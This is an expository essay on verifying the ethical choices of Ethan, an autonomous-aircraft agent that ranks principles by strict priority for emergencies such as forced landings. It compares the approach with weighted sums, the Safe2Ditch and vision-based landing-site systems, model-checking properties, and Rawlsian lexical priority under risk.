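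A defender of weighted sums could fairly reply that these weights are badly chosen, since nothing in the policy implies that colliding with people is only five times as bad as damaging the aircraft. With the other weights unchanged, the aircraft lands among the people if the weight for people is below 8, and under the power lines if it is above 8. But a designer has no obvious way to find this threshold without working through this particular emergency. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, raise the same complaint about planning for self-driving cars, where weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret.

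They also show that weights can reproduce strict priority exactly, provided that the weights rise steeply enough with rank and each rule has only a limited number of violation levels. For the low-fuel policy, doubling the weight at each rank is enough, giving 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The road then scores 10, the field with power lines 15 and the field with people 18, the same order as before. Doubling works because the lower weights add up to 15, one less than the weight for people. The scores can also be written as binary numbers, with one digit per rule from rank 5 down to rank 1. The road is 01010 (10), the field with power lines 01111 (15) and the field with people 10010 (18).

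A rank needs more than one binary digit when several principles share it. In the intruder policy, a plan can have zero, one or two violations at rank 2, so that rank needs two digits. The method of Halder and colleagues gives each rank-2 principle a weight of 1, rank 3 a weight of 4 and rank 4 a weight of 8. Turning left scores 1, returning to base scores 8 and the emergency landing scores 13.

The two approaches therefore disagree about how steep the weights should be. Whether any number of lesser harms should ever outweigh a greater one is a philosophical question that cannot be answered with arithmetic. Weights also have a technical limit. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that, outside special settings, a finite weighted sum allows lower priorities to be traded against higher ones. Steep enough weights will put any two given options in the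 right order, but in general no single set of weights works for every pair.

The difficulty arises because violations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one option has violation scores of 3.005 on the more important rule and 100 on the less important one, while another has scores of 3.006 and 2. Strict priority favours the first option because of a difference of 0.001. A weighted sum favours it only if the more important rule has more than 98,000 times the weight of the other, and a smaller difference would require an even larger ratio. Halder and colleagues regard this sensitivity to small differences as a fault in strict priority itself, so they sort violations into a few bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h can then count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse.

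Ethan uses the simplest possible version of this scheme, with two bands for each principle, violated or not violated. Exact weights therefore exist for any Ethan policy, and a difference of 0.001 can affect the choice between two plans only if it moves one of them from respecting a principle to violating it, or the reverse.

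## When the ordering takes over and where the options come from

For most of a flight, an Ethan agent doesn't use its ethical policy. Dennis and colleagues designed the ethical reasoning as a fallback, assuming that the agent's ordinary plans, already checked against the Rules of the Air, are ethical by default. The ordering takes over when no plan in the agent's library applies, or when the agent has tried a plan and it doesn't appear to be working.

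The brake failure is a case of the first kind. The agent's ordinary plans for requesting and following a take-off route all require the belief that all is well. When the agent learns that the brakes have failed, it loses that belief and has no plan it can use. The intruder is a case of the second kind. The library contains one plan for avoiding a collision: get a route to the right, follow it, and wait a set time for the turn to take effect. If the sensor still reports an aircraft head-on after the wait, the goal is unmet and the agent has no other plan to try.

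Dennis and Fisher gave a reason for this division in 2018. Developers can test or verify ordinary behaviour beforehand, but an emergency may require automated planning or machine learning, which are hard to verify. The ordering then filters the output of an unverified component.

The drawback is that the agent never compares an ordinary plan with alternatives while that plan applies. The guard on the right-turn plan doesn't check what lies to the right, so if a glider is there, the agent still requests a right turn first, even though a left turn might break a rule without endangering anyone.

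### The reasoning cycle

Gwendolen, the language that Ethan extends, stores each intention as a stack of steps. The agent carries out the top step of each stack in turn and checks its sensors and messages in between. When a step calls for a new plan, the agent collects the plans whose guards hold, selects one and turns it into an intention. Ethan changes what happens around that selection:

1. The agent records each plan it selects, including the values that filled in the plan's variables, and links the record to the goal.
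2. If the goal still needs a plan later, the agent leaves out any plan it has already used for that goal, even if the guard still holds.
3. If no plans remain, the agent sends the planner its current goal and the list of principles that apply in the current context.
4. The planner returns new plans, each with a violation label, and the agent adds them to its library.
5. The agent selects the most ethical untried plan according to the plan order.
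6. It carries out the plan and checks its sensors. If the goal is still unmet, it returns to step 2.

With the intruder, one query to the planner is enough for both rounds of choice, because the new plans stay in the agent's library.

The query in step 3 contains the principles but not their ranks. Dennis and colleagues considered sending the planner the whole policy and having it return only the best plan, but decided against this because it would reveal the policy to the planner. They call this undesirable in some cases but give no example. One such case might be when another company runs the planner and could learn how an operator ranks its own aircraft against other people's property. Even without the ranks, a planner that can observe which of its plans the agent carries out can work out parts of the order.

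Another, more practical reason to leave the choice to the agent is that the group's model checker examines the agent, not the planner, so the proof would not cover a choice the planner made.

### What the agent takes on trust

Dennis and colleagues had route-planning software in mind, but for their experiments with the prototype they hard-coded a "pseudo-planner" for each scenario, which returned a fixed set of labelled plans. The three emergencies therefore test how the agent chooses between options, not whether a machine could find or label them.

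The agent cannot check the labels either. If the label for the road omits a cyclist, the agent may land on the cyclist while following its policy. Dennis and Fisher found in 2018 that this gap was common in machine ethics. The systems they surveyed gathered evidence by very simple means or relied on an "oracle", a stand-in that supplies the facts in the right form. They proposed separate evidential reasoners, each responsible for one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy. These would assess the options and report to an "ethical arbiter", which would choose one. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Someone would still have to build the reasoners, however, and Dennis and Fisher acknowledged that the architecture solved none of the problems by itself.

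The agent never considers an option that the planner misses. Dennis and Fisher (2024) checked the agent's behaviour with every combination of four landing options and confirmed that it lands on the public road only if the empty field is unavailable. In that check, "unavailable" can mean either that there is no empty field or that the planner overlooked one, and the agent cannot tell which.

The first version of the Bristol robots described in the 2018 survey divided the space around the robot into a grid and evaluated every possible action. For practical reasons, a later version evaluated only a few options from the robot's controller, so the controller made implicit ethical choices when it drew up the list. The Bristol researchers were working on a remedy in which the ethical layer requests more options if those it has are not ethical enough. Ethan, however, requests more only when it has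 run out of plans, so if the planner returns only the field with people in it, the agent lands there without asking for an alternative.

### Several attempts, or only one

The agent judges each plan separately, so it does not add up violations across successive attempts. By the time the aircraft escapes the intruder, it has broken the turn-right rule and risked hitting another aircraft, for total violations of {4, 2}. Returning to base immediately would have violated only {4}.

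Ignoring past violations does not change which plan the agent picks next, because adding the same violations to every remaining plan leaves their order unchanged. The problem is a lack of foresight, because a plan's label does not reflect how likely the plan is to succeed. Suppose three plans each violate one principle of rank 3 and will probably fail, while a fourth violates two principles of rank 3 and is certain to work. The agent tries the three doubtful plans first, and if they all fail, it ends up with five violations instead of two.

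This trial and error is still reasonable against an intruder, because the aircraft is still flying after a failed turn and can try something else. But once it has landed on the road, it can't return to its library for the next-best site, so any change of plan has to come during the descent, while another site is within reach. The low-fuel scenario has no such step, because the planner labels the three sites once and the agent picks one. The rule against reusing plans could even be a hindrance, because an agent that gives up an approach while a tractor is crossing the field will not reconsider that plan after the tractor has left.

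### Safe2Ditch

Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center worked on the parts that Ethan does not cover. *Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) describes software that picks a crash site for a failing drone, flies it there and checks the site for people during the descent. The software was meant for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) and ran on a small onboard computer. NASA's *Safe2Ditch* page now lists the project as archived.

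The stated order of priorities is the safety of people on the ground, then property on the ground, then the aircraft and its payload. Ethan's low-fuel policy also puts property above the aircraft, but its four formal principles do not. The order does not include animals.

Safe2Ditch starts with a database of possible sites that lists each one's location, size and probability of being clear of people. When an emergency begins, the software estimates how long the drone can keep flying and discards the sites the drone cannot reach. It scores the rest on distance, size and the probability of being clear, using weights set before the flight. A distant site can therefore score higher than a nearby one if it is more likely to be clear. If no site is in range, the drone starts to descend from where it is.

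Unlike an Ethan policy, the software does not encode the stated order as a rule. The selector adds up weighted factors, and none of the factors Glaab and colleagues list measures property damage. The main protection for property is that whoever compiles the database can leave out a site next to a greenhouse. That works as long as a suitable site is in range, but when none is, it gives the software no way to choose between a greenhouse and a parked car.

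The vision check looks for movement by comparing successive camera images and allowing for the drone's own motion. It treats anything else that moves as a possible person, animal or vehicle. If it finds even one moving object inside the site, the drone goes elsewhere. The check would not detect someone asleep on the grass, and Glaab and colleagues suggest that an audible warning could make people move.

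The prototype made 13 test flights in 2018, with one preferred landing site and one alternative. On seven flights, a radio-controlled truck carrying a foam board about the size of a person drove around the preferred site. On the other six, the site was empty, and the drone descended to about 2 metres each time without a false alarm. A safety pilot then landed it. The pilot started each emergency with a switch because the prototype could not yet detect failures.

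The camera system picked up the truck within about 1.5 seconds on average, but the decision to divert took an average of 11 seconds from a cruising height of 60 metres and 40 seconds from 120 metres. Descending at 1.5 metres per second, the drone can lose 60 metres of height in 40 seconds. Most of the delay came from working out where on the ground the truck was, and therefore whether it was inside the site. In the slowest case, the drone was down to 31 metres when it diverted.

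In the 2019 tests, the aircraft had no alternative landing site. *Safe2Ditch Steer-to-Clear Development and Flight Testing*, by Petty, Glaab and Glaab, reports 19 flights to a single circle, 9 metres in radius, occupied by a truck. The software divided the circle into quarters, located the truck and, at a height of 20 metres, committed to landing in the opposite quarter. It chose the correct quarter on 13 flights (68%). In simulations with perfect position data, it had chosen correctly every time.

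The vision system found the truck in the image on all 19 flights. The failures came from converting the truck's place in the image into a position on the ground, which depends on the drone's satellite positioning and measured tilt. Petty and colleagues estimate that the position error had to be below 2 to 3 metres, but at the commitment height it reached about 8 metres. At times the software placed the truck outside the circle. The drone lands in the middle of a site where it detects no occupants, so this error can bring it closer to the person it is meant to avoid.

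These results are the best evidence of how much Ethan's labelling assumption leaves out. "Land as far from the person as possible" is a much simpler rule than an ethical policy. The software applied it correctly but picked the wrong quarter on nearly a third of the flights because its information about the person was wrong.

### Finding sites with newer vision systems

Safe2Ditch needed a list of sites prepared in advance. More recent systems look for sites in camera images, usually by segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel to a class such as grass, road or person. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (De la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) gives these classes risk scores, from 0 for grass to 4 for people and vehicles. Its system keeps the highest score recorded at each spot, so a road stays risky after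 a car has passed, and looks for a landing place that is both low-risk and close.

They tested it on an emulated drone moving through recorded video of four urban scenes. Between 90% and 100% of its landings succeeded, compared with 45% to 86% for landing spots chosen at random. A landing counted as successful if no high-risk pixel lay within half a metre of the target. The researchers had no independent record of what was on the ground, so they used segmentation from a virtual camera at 30 metres as the reference. Landing near a person whom that segmentation missed would not have counted as a failure.

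*Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing* (Qian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system closest to Ethan in design, which keeps perception separate from explicit rules. The system converts the segmented image into a graph of objects and their relations, each with a probability. It then marks hazards, such as a paved area that contains a person, using rules that a language model drafted and people reviewed. In 61 of 72 simulated scenes, it chose a spot inside the zone that human annotators had marked as safe. Two methods based on vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, did so in 57 and 37 scenes.

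Qian and colleagues trace all 11 failures to perception. In one scene, the network labelled pipes as a surface fit for landing and the surrounding concrete as water. The rules take only 20 milliseconds of the roughly one second that the system needs for each image on a small onboard computer. But they give any site with a detected hazard a score of zero, so if every site has one, the system has no basis for picking the least bad.

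*A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often general-purpose vision-language models misjudge a landing site. It compares five models' answers with human judgements, using satellite or aerial images of candidate sites in Potsdam and Nanjing. The table restates the paper's precision and recall figures as error rates.

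| Model | Potsdam: approved sites that were unsuitable | Potsdam: suitable sites rejected | Nanjing: approved sites that were unsuitable | Nanjing: suitable sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 49.1% | 16.7% | 36.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 17.0% | 22.8% | 13.7% | 30.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14.0% | 35.1% | 11.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 42.1% | 7.8% | 25.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 24.5% | 29.8% | 16.1% | 17.5% |

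For an agent like Ethan, these errors correspond to the two weaknesses of its planner. Approving an unsuitable site produces a label that omits a violation, and rejecting a suitable one removes an option the agent should have had. In Potsdam, Claude approved unsuitable sites least often, but it rejected almost half of the suitable ones. Models can also reject a site because of a nonexistent hazard, such as the wildlife that led a vision-language model to refuse to land a drone on a rooftop in one trial in *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025).

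Hua and colleagues also tested whether a model could compare sites. They gave Doubao 200 sets of four sites, with map data and details such as the time of day, since a school playground may be empty at midnight and full at ten in the morning. Doubao classified the best site as suitable and the worst as unsuitable in 68% of the Potsdam sets and 67% of the Nanjing sets. It rejected the best site or approved the worst in 11% of the Potsdam sets and 8% of the Nanjing sets. Without the map data, these serious errors rose to 28% and 27%. Hua and colleagues also warn that the models run on remote servers, and the delay may make them unusable when time is very short. They suggest preparing a regional map of landing risks in advance, similar to the Safe2Ditch database.

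Two papers from mid-2026 show that perception systems are still far from supplying the information an ethical policy needs. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) reports that a detector chose open grassy medians in 94% of test frames from real drone video. That is a good result for finding an acceptable site, but it doesn't measure completed landings. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) notes that most systems still judge each frame separately and do not model their own uncertainty. An agent that receives only "safe" or "unsafe" from such a system cannot distinguish a judgment based on a clear view of an empty field from a guess.

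Ethan also needs a label for the principle each site would violate, which a single risk score does not provide. De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues give people and vehicles the same score, although Ethan's low-fuel policy ranks hitting a person well above hitting an object on the ground. The object classes that Qian and colleagues use separate people, dogs and cars, which would be enough to label some violations, but they do not include power lines, the hazard that distinguishes one of the three sites in the low-fuel case. Map data of the kind that Hua and colleagues use can include power lines, so a working labeller would probably have to combine a map of fixed hazards with a camera that detects people.

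## What the model checking proves

The proof for the Ethan agent covers only which plan the agent selects, not perception or planning. It takes as given the plans and the principles each is labeled as violating. Dennis and colleagues verified that whenever the agent selects a plan that violates a principle, every plan it knows of and has not yet tried violates a principle at least as serious. This comparison excludes options the planner missed and plans that have already failed.

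As with the toy agent, the proof is about what the agent believes. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) express this as a change from □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) to □B ¬bad (the agent always believes nothing bad is happening).

To draw a conclusion about the real aircraft, engineers add their assumptions as separate statements. For a forced landing, they would assume, among other things, that the labels are correct and that the autopilot flies the route the agent selects.

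### Four properties for the intruder

Dennis and colleagues ran their checks on the intruder scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and a right turn has failed. Their model checker, AJPF, can check statements about an agent's beliefs, but its property language had no terms for ethics. They therefore made Ethan record extra beliefs as it runs: which plans apply, which it has already tried for the current goal, which principles each plan violates, and which principles the selected plan violates.

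From these records, a few rules derive a belief called "others violate", written others_violate(L), where L is a list of principles:

1. A plan is untried if it applies and the agent has no record of trying it.
2. A plan violates something in L if at least one principle in its label is in L.
3. The agent searches for an untried plan that violates nothing in L.
4. If it finds none, others_violate(L) is true.

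Step 4 treats anything the agent cannot derive as false. This means that others_violate(L) is also true when there are no untried plans left.

The policy for this scenario has four principles: φ₁, keep to the turn-right rule (rank 2); φ₂, keep to the 500-foot rule (rank 2); φ₃, do not hit objects on the ground (rank 3); and φ₄, do not hit another aircraft (rank 4). The belief concern(φ) means that the selected plan violates φ. Each principle has one property.

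| Property | Translation |
|---|---|
| □(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])) | If the selected plan breaks the turn-right rule, every untried plan violates at least one of the four principles. |
| □(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])) | If it breaks the 500-foot rule, every untried plan breaks that rule or risks hitting an object or an aircraft. |
| □(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄])) | If it risks hitting an object on the ground, every untried plan risks hitting an object or an aircraft. |
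| □(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄])) | If it risks hitting an aircraft, every untried plan does too. |

In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so each of the planner's three plans could succeed or fail. All four properties held. Each check explored 54 model states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a 3.06 GHz iMac with 4 GB of memory.

Dennis and colleagues called the work preliminary and left open how well it would scale. They also disliked having to add beliefs only for verification, because an agent's beliefs can affect what it does.

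### A wrong choice that passes

These properties are weaker than the plan order. The plan order puts the emergency landing {4, 3, 2} last, but if the left turn has failed too, a bug could make the agent choose the landing over returning to base {4} without violating these properties.

The landing violates φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, so the second, third and fourth properties apply. Each requires the return to base to violate something on its list. Returning to base violates φ₄, which is on all three lists, so the model checker would report no fault.

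The agent can try the three plans in six different orders. The plan order permits only one of them, but the properties permit two.

| Order of attempts | Four properties | Plan order |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, base, landing | Hold | Correct |
| Left turn, landing, base | Hold | Wrong |
| Any of the four that start with base or landing | Fail | Wrong |

Only the fourth property rules out the four orders in the last row, because the untried left turn does not risk hitting an aircraft. The other three properties test little in this scenario. The first can fail only if an untried plan violates nothing, and all three of the planner's plans violate something. The second and third apply only when the agent selects the landing, and a correct agent selects it last, when no other plan is left to compare it with.

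Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that the four properties were not the whole story. They wrote that "further similar properties" can be used to establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, but did not list any. One is enough to close the gap here:

□((B concern(φ₃) ∧ B concern(φ₄)) → B others_violate([φ₃]))

If the selected plan endangers both an aircraft and objects on the ground, every untried plan must also endanger objects on the ground. The faulty agent violates this property because returning to base, which it has not tried, would not endanger objects on the ground. The correct agent satisfies the property, and the existing belief rules are enough to state it.

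The same repair works for any policy in which each principle has its own rank. The published properties require every untried plan to violate the same principle as the selected plan, or a more serious one. A more serious principle should count only if the selected plan does not violate it, because a violation that both plans share is no reason to prefer either.

The turn-right rule and the 500-foot rule both have rank 2, but the list in the second property omits the turn-right rule. If one plan broke only the 500-foot rule and another broke only the turn-right rule, the plan order would treat them as equal and the agent could choose either. If it chose the plan that broke the 500-foot rule, the property would fail even though the agent had done nothing wrong. None of the published plans breaks only the 500-foot rule, so this false alarm never occurred. A complete set of properties would add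 φ₁ to the list and also count violations at rank 2, since breaking both rules is worse than breaking one.

The simple form of the property is correct for the gravest principle, provided no other principle shares its rank. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used it for a robot that tries to keep a human from falling into a hole. They proved that the robot selects an action it predicts will end with the human in the hole only if it predicts the same result for every other action.

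The 2013 paper's summary is therefore too strong when it describes a formal proof that the prototype acts unethically only if its other options are "even less ethical". The published agent chooses correctly, but the four properties would also have held for an agent that wrongly chose the landing.

### Three ways to vary the search

A model checker covers every case in its model, so a proof also depends on what the model allows to vary. In the 2021 slides, Dennis listed three designs for the aircraft.

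One design tests the comparison of plans in general, without relying on a particular emergency. The plans have no content, such as a turn or a landing site, and the model checker gives them every possible combination of violations. Dennis reports checking that the aircraft always selected the least unethical plan. Four principles allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations of violations per plan, so two plans give 256 pairs. These include cases missing from all three emergencies, such as a plan that violates both rank-2 principles against one that violates only the first.

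Dennis and Fisher describe a similar check on a robot that compared tasks using Asimov's laws. For each pair of tasks, the model checker tried all three possibilities under a given law: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. They verified, for example, that the robot chose a task that violated the third law only if every alternative violated the first or second.

Even so, checking many cases cannot make up for a weak property. Once the missing φ₁ is added to the second list, an agent that compares only the gravest violation in each plan satisfies all four of the 2013 properties for all 256 pairs. If the gravest violation in the plan it chooses is no worse than the gravest in the other plan, then none of the chosen plan's lesser violations can be worse than that either.

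A second design fixes the plans and their labels but varies which plans are available. This is the check, mentioned earlier, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if there is no empty field. The slides give the condition as no field at all, even one with people in it, but the 2024 paper specifies an empty field. Each of the four landing sites can be available or not, which gives 16 combinations. The table shows what the plan order requires for each, using the formal principles and the 2024 labels.

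| Sites available | Combinations | Where the aircraft lands |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field, with or without others | 8 | Empty field |
| Road, but no empty field or power-line field | 2 | Road |
| Power-line field, but no empty field or road | 2 | Power-line field |
| Road and power-line field, but no empty field | 2 | Either, because they tie |
| Only the field with people | 1 | Field with people |
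| None | 1 | No plan to select |

Dennis and Fisher present this design as a way to check whether the principles and their order produce the behaviour that people want. But the statement about the road is a poor test of the order because it is true for any order. Landing in the empty field violates none of the principles, so the aircraft always prefers it to the road. If a designer reversed the four principles, the aircraft would prefer the field with people to the road, but it would still land on the road only when it had no empty field.

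A better test is whether the aircraft lands among people only when it has no other site. The reversed order fails this test when the field with people and the road are available but the empty field is not. Dennis and Fisher write that they checked the road "and so on", which presumably covers this case too.

The remaining design fixes the plans and labels and varies whether each plan succeeds. The 2013 check on the intruder used this design. It shows whether the agent keeps to the policy after a plan fails, but it cannot show how the agent would treat a plan with a label that is not in the scenario. Dennis listed the same three designs again in 2023.

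### A correct program with the wrong order

Developers can make a mistake in the program that applies the rules, or in the rules themselves. Dennis and Fisher made this distinction in 2018 and noted that the rules are likely to be complex. Even in a fairly simple study of a care robot, the rules divided the possible choices into 13 regions, each with its own combination of ethical features.

Their 2024 paper matches the two kinds of mistake to two kinds of check, which software engineers call verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program always picks the option its rules rank as least unethical. Validation puts the program into specific situations where people already know what it should do.

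The 2013 paper happens to contain an example of why both are necessary. Its printed program for the brake failure, as described earlier, reverses the ranks in the text, so an agent that followed the paper's own rule would head for the manned aircraft. The labels become:

- turn left: {4, 3}
- turn right: {4, 2}
- straight on: {1}

This agent would still pass a set of properties written from the same ranks. A collision with a manned aircraft is now the least grave violation, and both turns violate some principle, so the agent may choose the collision.

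Properties written from the ranks in the text would expose the mistake, because they would require both turns to endanger a manned aircraft too, and neither does. The model checker can therefore catch a reversed order only if whoever writes the properties takes the order from a source other than the program.

The reversal is probably a slip in the printed listing, since the published agent turns left. The same paper's listing for the intruder numbers its principles correctly, so the slip does not affect the verified scenario. But such slips are easy to make, and Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns that a typing error could reverse the priorities of one of the Bristol robots even if the code remained valid.

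*Formal Raising*, which compares actions by counting violations one priority level at a time, states that any proof holds only relative to the chosen specification and the model of the world. A proof therefore cannot show that the specification is the right one.

### The house that would not evacuate

A mistake in the rules can also be much harder to see than a reversed list. Dennis and Fisher describe one in a smart home they helped program. The home can turn on the lights and try to evacuate its occupants. Its rules come from the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other conditions, the good must outweigh the bad, and a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one.

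The researchers gave the safety of the occupants a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses resources. They then considered a fire at night, when people can leave only if the lights are on for them to see. Turning on the lights and evacuating is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the good easily outweighs the bad.

The home still did not evacuate its occupants. Having the lights on counted as a bad consequence and was also how people would reach safety, so the principle ruled it out. The program had applied its rules correctly, but the researchers who wrote them had not fully grasped what the principle would forbid.

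Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue that a system with explicit rules still needs further verification after the people affected have approved the rules, which some researchers dispute. The description looked straightforward, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. The developers themselves could not agree on a satisfactory fix. Dennis and Fisher have since moved towards treating the use of resources as a further effect of having the lights on, which would take it out of the chain that leads to safety.

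An ordered policy is simpler than the principle of double effect, and its designers can at least read the order from top to bottom. Its results can still surprise them, for instance when splitting one principle into two changes how many violations a plan has.

The most direct way to find such problems is to state the desired behaviour without referring to the rules. For the smart home, Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that it always chose to evacuate if there was a fire, whatever the time of day. For the brake failure, the property could be that the aircraft never continues towards a manned aircraft while it can still turn off the runway. Checking that property would reveal the reversed ranks even if nobody knew the correct ones. In the 2021 slides, Dennis also proposed "sanity checking" for overriding safety concerns and legal constraints.

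These checks cover only the situations that somebody thinks to write down, and they have to be repeated whenever the policy changes. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could check itself against standard scenarios as it learns, and flag any preference that conflicts with them. Nallur was less optimistic in 2020, writing that model checkers could not keep up in real time with an aircraft whose context and policies keep changing. The four checks on the intruder took about a minute and a half in total, which is fine before a flight but could be too long during a forced landing.

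### Proofs from ranked rules, and scores from behaviour

Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, also set out to prove that an agent follows ranked moral rules. They use a theorem prover, which searches for a logical argument instead of working through the possible runs. Their method turns a ranking of two rules into conditions that the agent must always meet:

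- If the higher rule applies, the agent obeys it.
- If only the lower rule applies, the agent obeys that one.
- If both apply and some choice satisfies both, the agent makes such a choice.

In the main example, agent C must turn down a meeting date that A proposed and give a reason. Two of the four possible reasons would hurt A: that C has a date with A's wife, and that A is bad at organising meetings. C's rule against hurting people ranks above its rule against lying. The conditions imply that C gives the true reason if it is harmless, and otherwise gives one of the two harmless false ones.

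The third condition stops C from lying when telling the truth would hurt nobody. It makes the lower rule apply when the higher one does not settle the choice, which the 2013 properties do not do. The first condition, however, assumes that the agent can always obey the higher rule. Like a hard prohibition, it gives no guidance when every option breaks that rule.

Theorem provers can handle richer statements than most model checkers, but their failures are harder to interpret. If the prover finds no proof, the agent may be faulty, or the prover may have failed to find a valid proof. Mermet and Simon worked out their conditions for only two rules, though they expected the approach to extend to more.

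Another approach is to score what the machine does instead of checking its program. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, described in *REBAR*, and tried it on a simulated military drone that searches an area for targets such as a mobile radar. They broke down five broad principles, such as reliability and governability, into 135 observable behaviours, each of which the drone passes or fails. Every test has a difficulty rating based on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude.

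Across 215 simulated configurations, the drone was good at identifying objects and usually completed its mission, but it was bad at refraining from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely. If the drone had no rule about bystanders, a proof that it followed its rules would not have revealed this failure.

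Their tests also include the camera and the object detector, which the Ethan proof leaves out. Unlike the proof, the tests provide no guarantee, because 215 configurations are only a sample of what the drone might meet. People also have to choose the benchmark's 135 behaviours and write the software that scores them, which Diller and colleagues describe as very labour-intensive.

The scores can mislead when read without their confidence figures. The score for a group of behaviours is the lowest difficulty rating among the tests the drone passed, and the confidence figure is the share of tests it passed. In one of the paper's examples, a drone that passes two tests rated 30 and 80 scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails the easier test, its score rises to 80 and its confidence falls to 50%, so the drone looks better on score alone after failing a test.

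## What strict priority assumes about harm and risk

A proof that the agent follows its policy doesn't show that the policy compares harms sensibly. Ethan compares harms by strict (or lexical) priority, so no amount of a lower-ranked harm can outweigh a higher-ranked one. The violation labels add three more premises: a plan either violates a principle or doesn't, the number of people in danger doesn't matter, and the likelihood of a violation doesn't matter once the principle is on the label.

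The table uses the low-fuel policy to test these premises. That policy ranks people 5, critical infrastructure 4, objects on the ground 3 and the aircraft 1. Using any site would also break the 500-foot rule (rank 2), so the labels here omit it.

| Premise | One site | The other site | Where the aircraft lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Would bruise a walker {5} | Would kill a walker {5} | Either |
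| Numbers | One walker {5} | A fair with 300 visitors {5} | Either |
| Numbers, plus a greenhouse | One walker and a greenhouse {5, 3} | A fair with 300 visitors {5} | The fair |
| Probability | 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone {5} | Certain loss of a hospital's power supply {4} | On the hospital's power line |
| No trade-offs | Would bruise a walker {5} | Would wreck a power line, parked cars and the aircraft {4, 3, 1} | On the power line |

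The greenhouse case is the worst of these. One walker and 300 visitors count the same at rank 5, so the comparison moves down to rank 3, and the aircraft goes into the fair to avoid breaking a few panes of glass, which nobody who put people at the top of the order would want.

In the hospital case, the agent accepts a guaranteed blackout to avoid a tiny risk, and this may not even protect people. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a patient is harmed before the backup generators start. The power line is then ten times more dangerous to people than the field, but its label covers only infrastructure. If the planner counted this indirect harm and added people to the label, the two sites would tie at rank 5 and the aircraft would land in the field.

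The ban on trade-offs is easiest to defend when the higher-ranked harm is certain and grave. Few people would object to an aircraft that wrecked any number of fence posts to avoid killing someone. But rank 5 covers everything from a bruise to a death, so the policy also puts preventing a bruise ahead of protecting a hospital's electricity supply.

### Rawls and the case for an order

Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) takes the term "lexical priority" from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's final statement of the principles of justice, reproduced in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice*, ranks them "in lexical order", so that a society may restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty. This ban on trade-offs is as strict as Ethan's. *On the Lexical Ordering of Social States According To Rawls' Principles* (1992) explains that basic liberty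 may not be sacrificed for wealth, and that no gain to people who are better off, however large, justifies even a minute loss to the least prosperous.

Engineers might share Rawls's reason for ranking principles. According to *Lexical priority* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), one purpose of his theory was to replace the intuitive balancing of values in everyday moral thinking with something systematic that was not utilitarian. Encyclopedia.com's entry on *A Theory of Justice* describes the "priority problem" that Rawls saw in intuitionism, which gives no way to establish how important one principle is relative to another. He suggested ranking the principles to solve this problem. An aircraft agent needs a ranking more than a person does because it has no intuitions to fall back on.

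However, Rawls was ranking principles for the institutions of a society, where a legislator can usually tell whether a law restricts a basic liberty. A planner assessing a meadow from 300 metres up can determine only that there is some chance someone is in it, and Rawls did not design his order to specify how large that chance must be before the top principle applies.

### Which risks belong on the label

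Ethan relies on the planner to decide which dangers to label. The 2013 labels already reflect an unstated judgment about this. The label for the empty public road does not mention people, although a car could come round the bend. Dennis and colleagues evidently considered that chance too small to include.

Huemer argues that anyone who believes in lexical priority can treat risk in three ways, all of which have problems: any chance of violating the higher principle counts, only certainty counts, or only chances above some threshold count.

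Suppose any chance of injury counts and the aircraft can compare probabilities. Landing in one field carries a 100-in-a-million chance of injuring someone and no other danger. Landing on a hospital's power line carries a 99-in-a-million chance and also cuts off the hospital's electricity. Under strict priority, the aircraft must choose the power line, because the risk of injury is lower by one in a million. The lower principles would matter only if two sites had exactly the same probability of injury, which almost never happens with estimated figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this approach "implausibly fanatical" because it minimises the chance of a violation whatever else is lost.

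Ethan's labels do not contain probabilities, so the same rule would have the opposite effect. Almost any landing has some chance of injuring someone, so almost every site would get a 5. The top principle would then rarely distinguish between sites, and the choice would almost always depend on the lower ones. For example, a nearly empty field with a greenhouse would rank below the fair.

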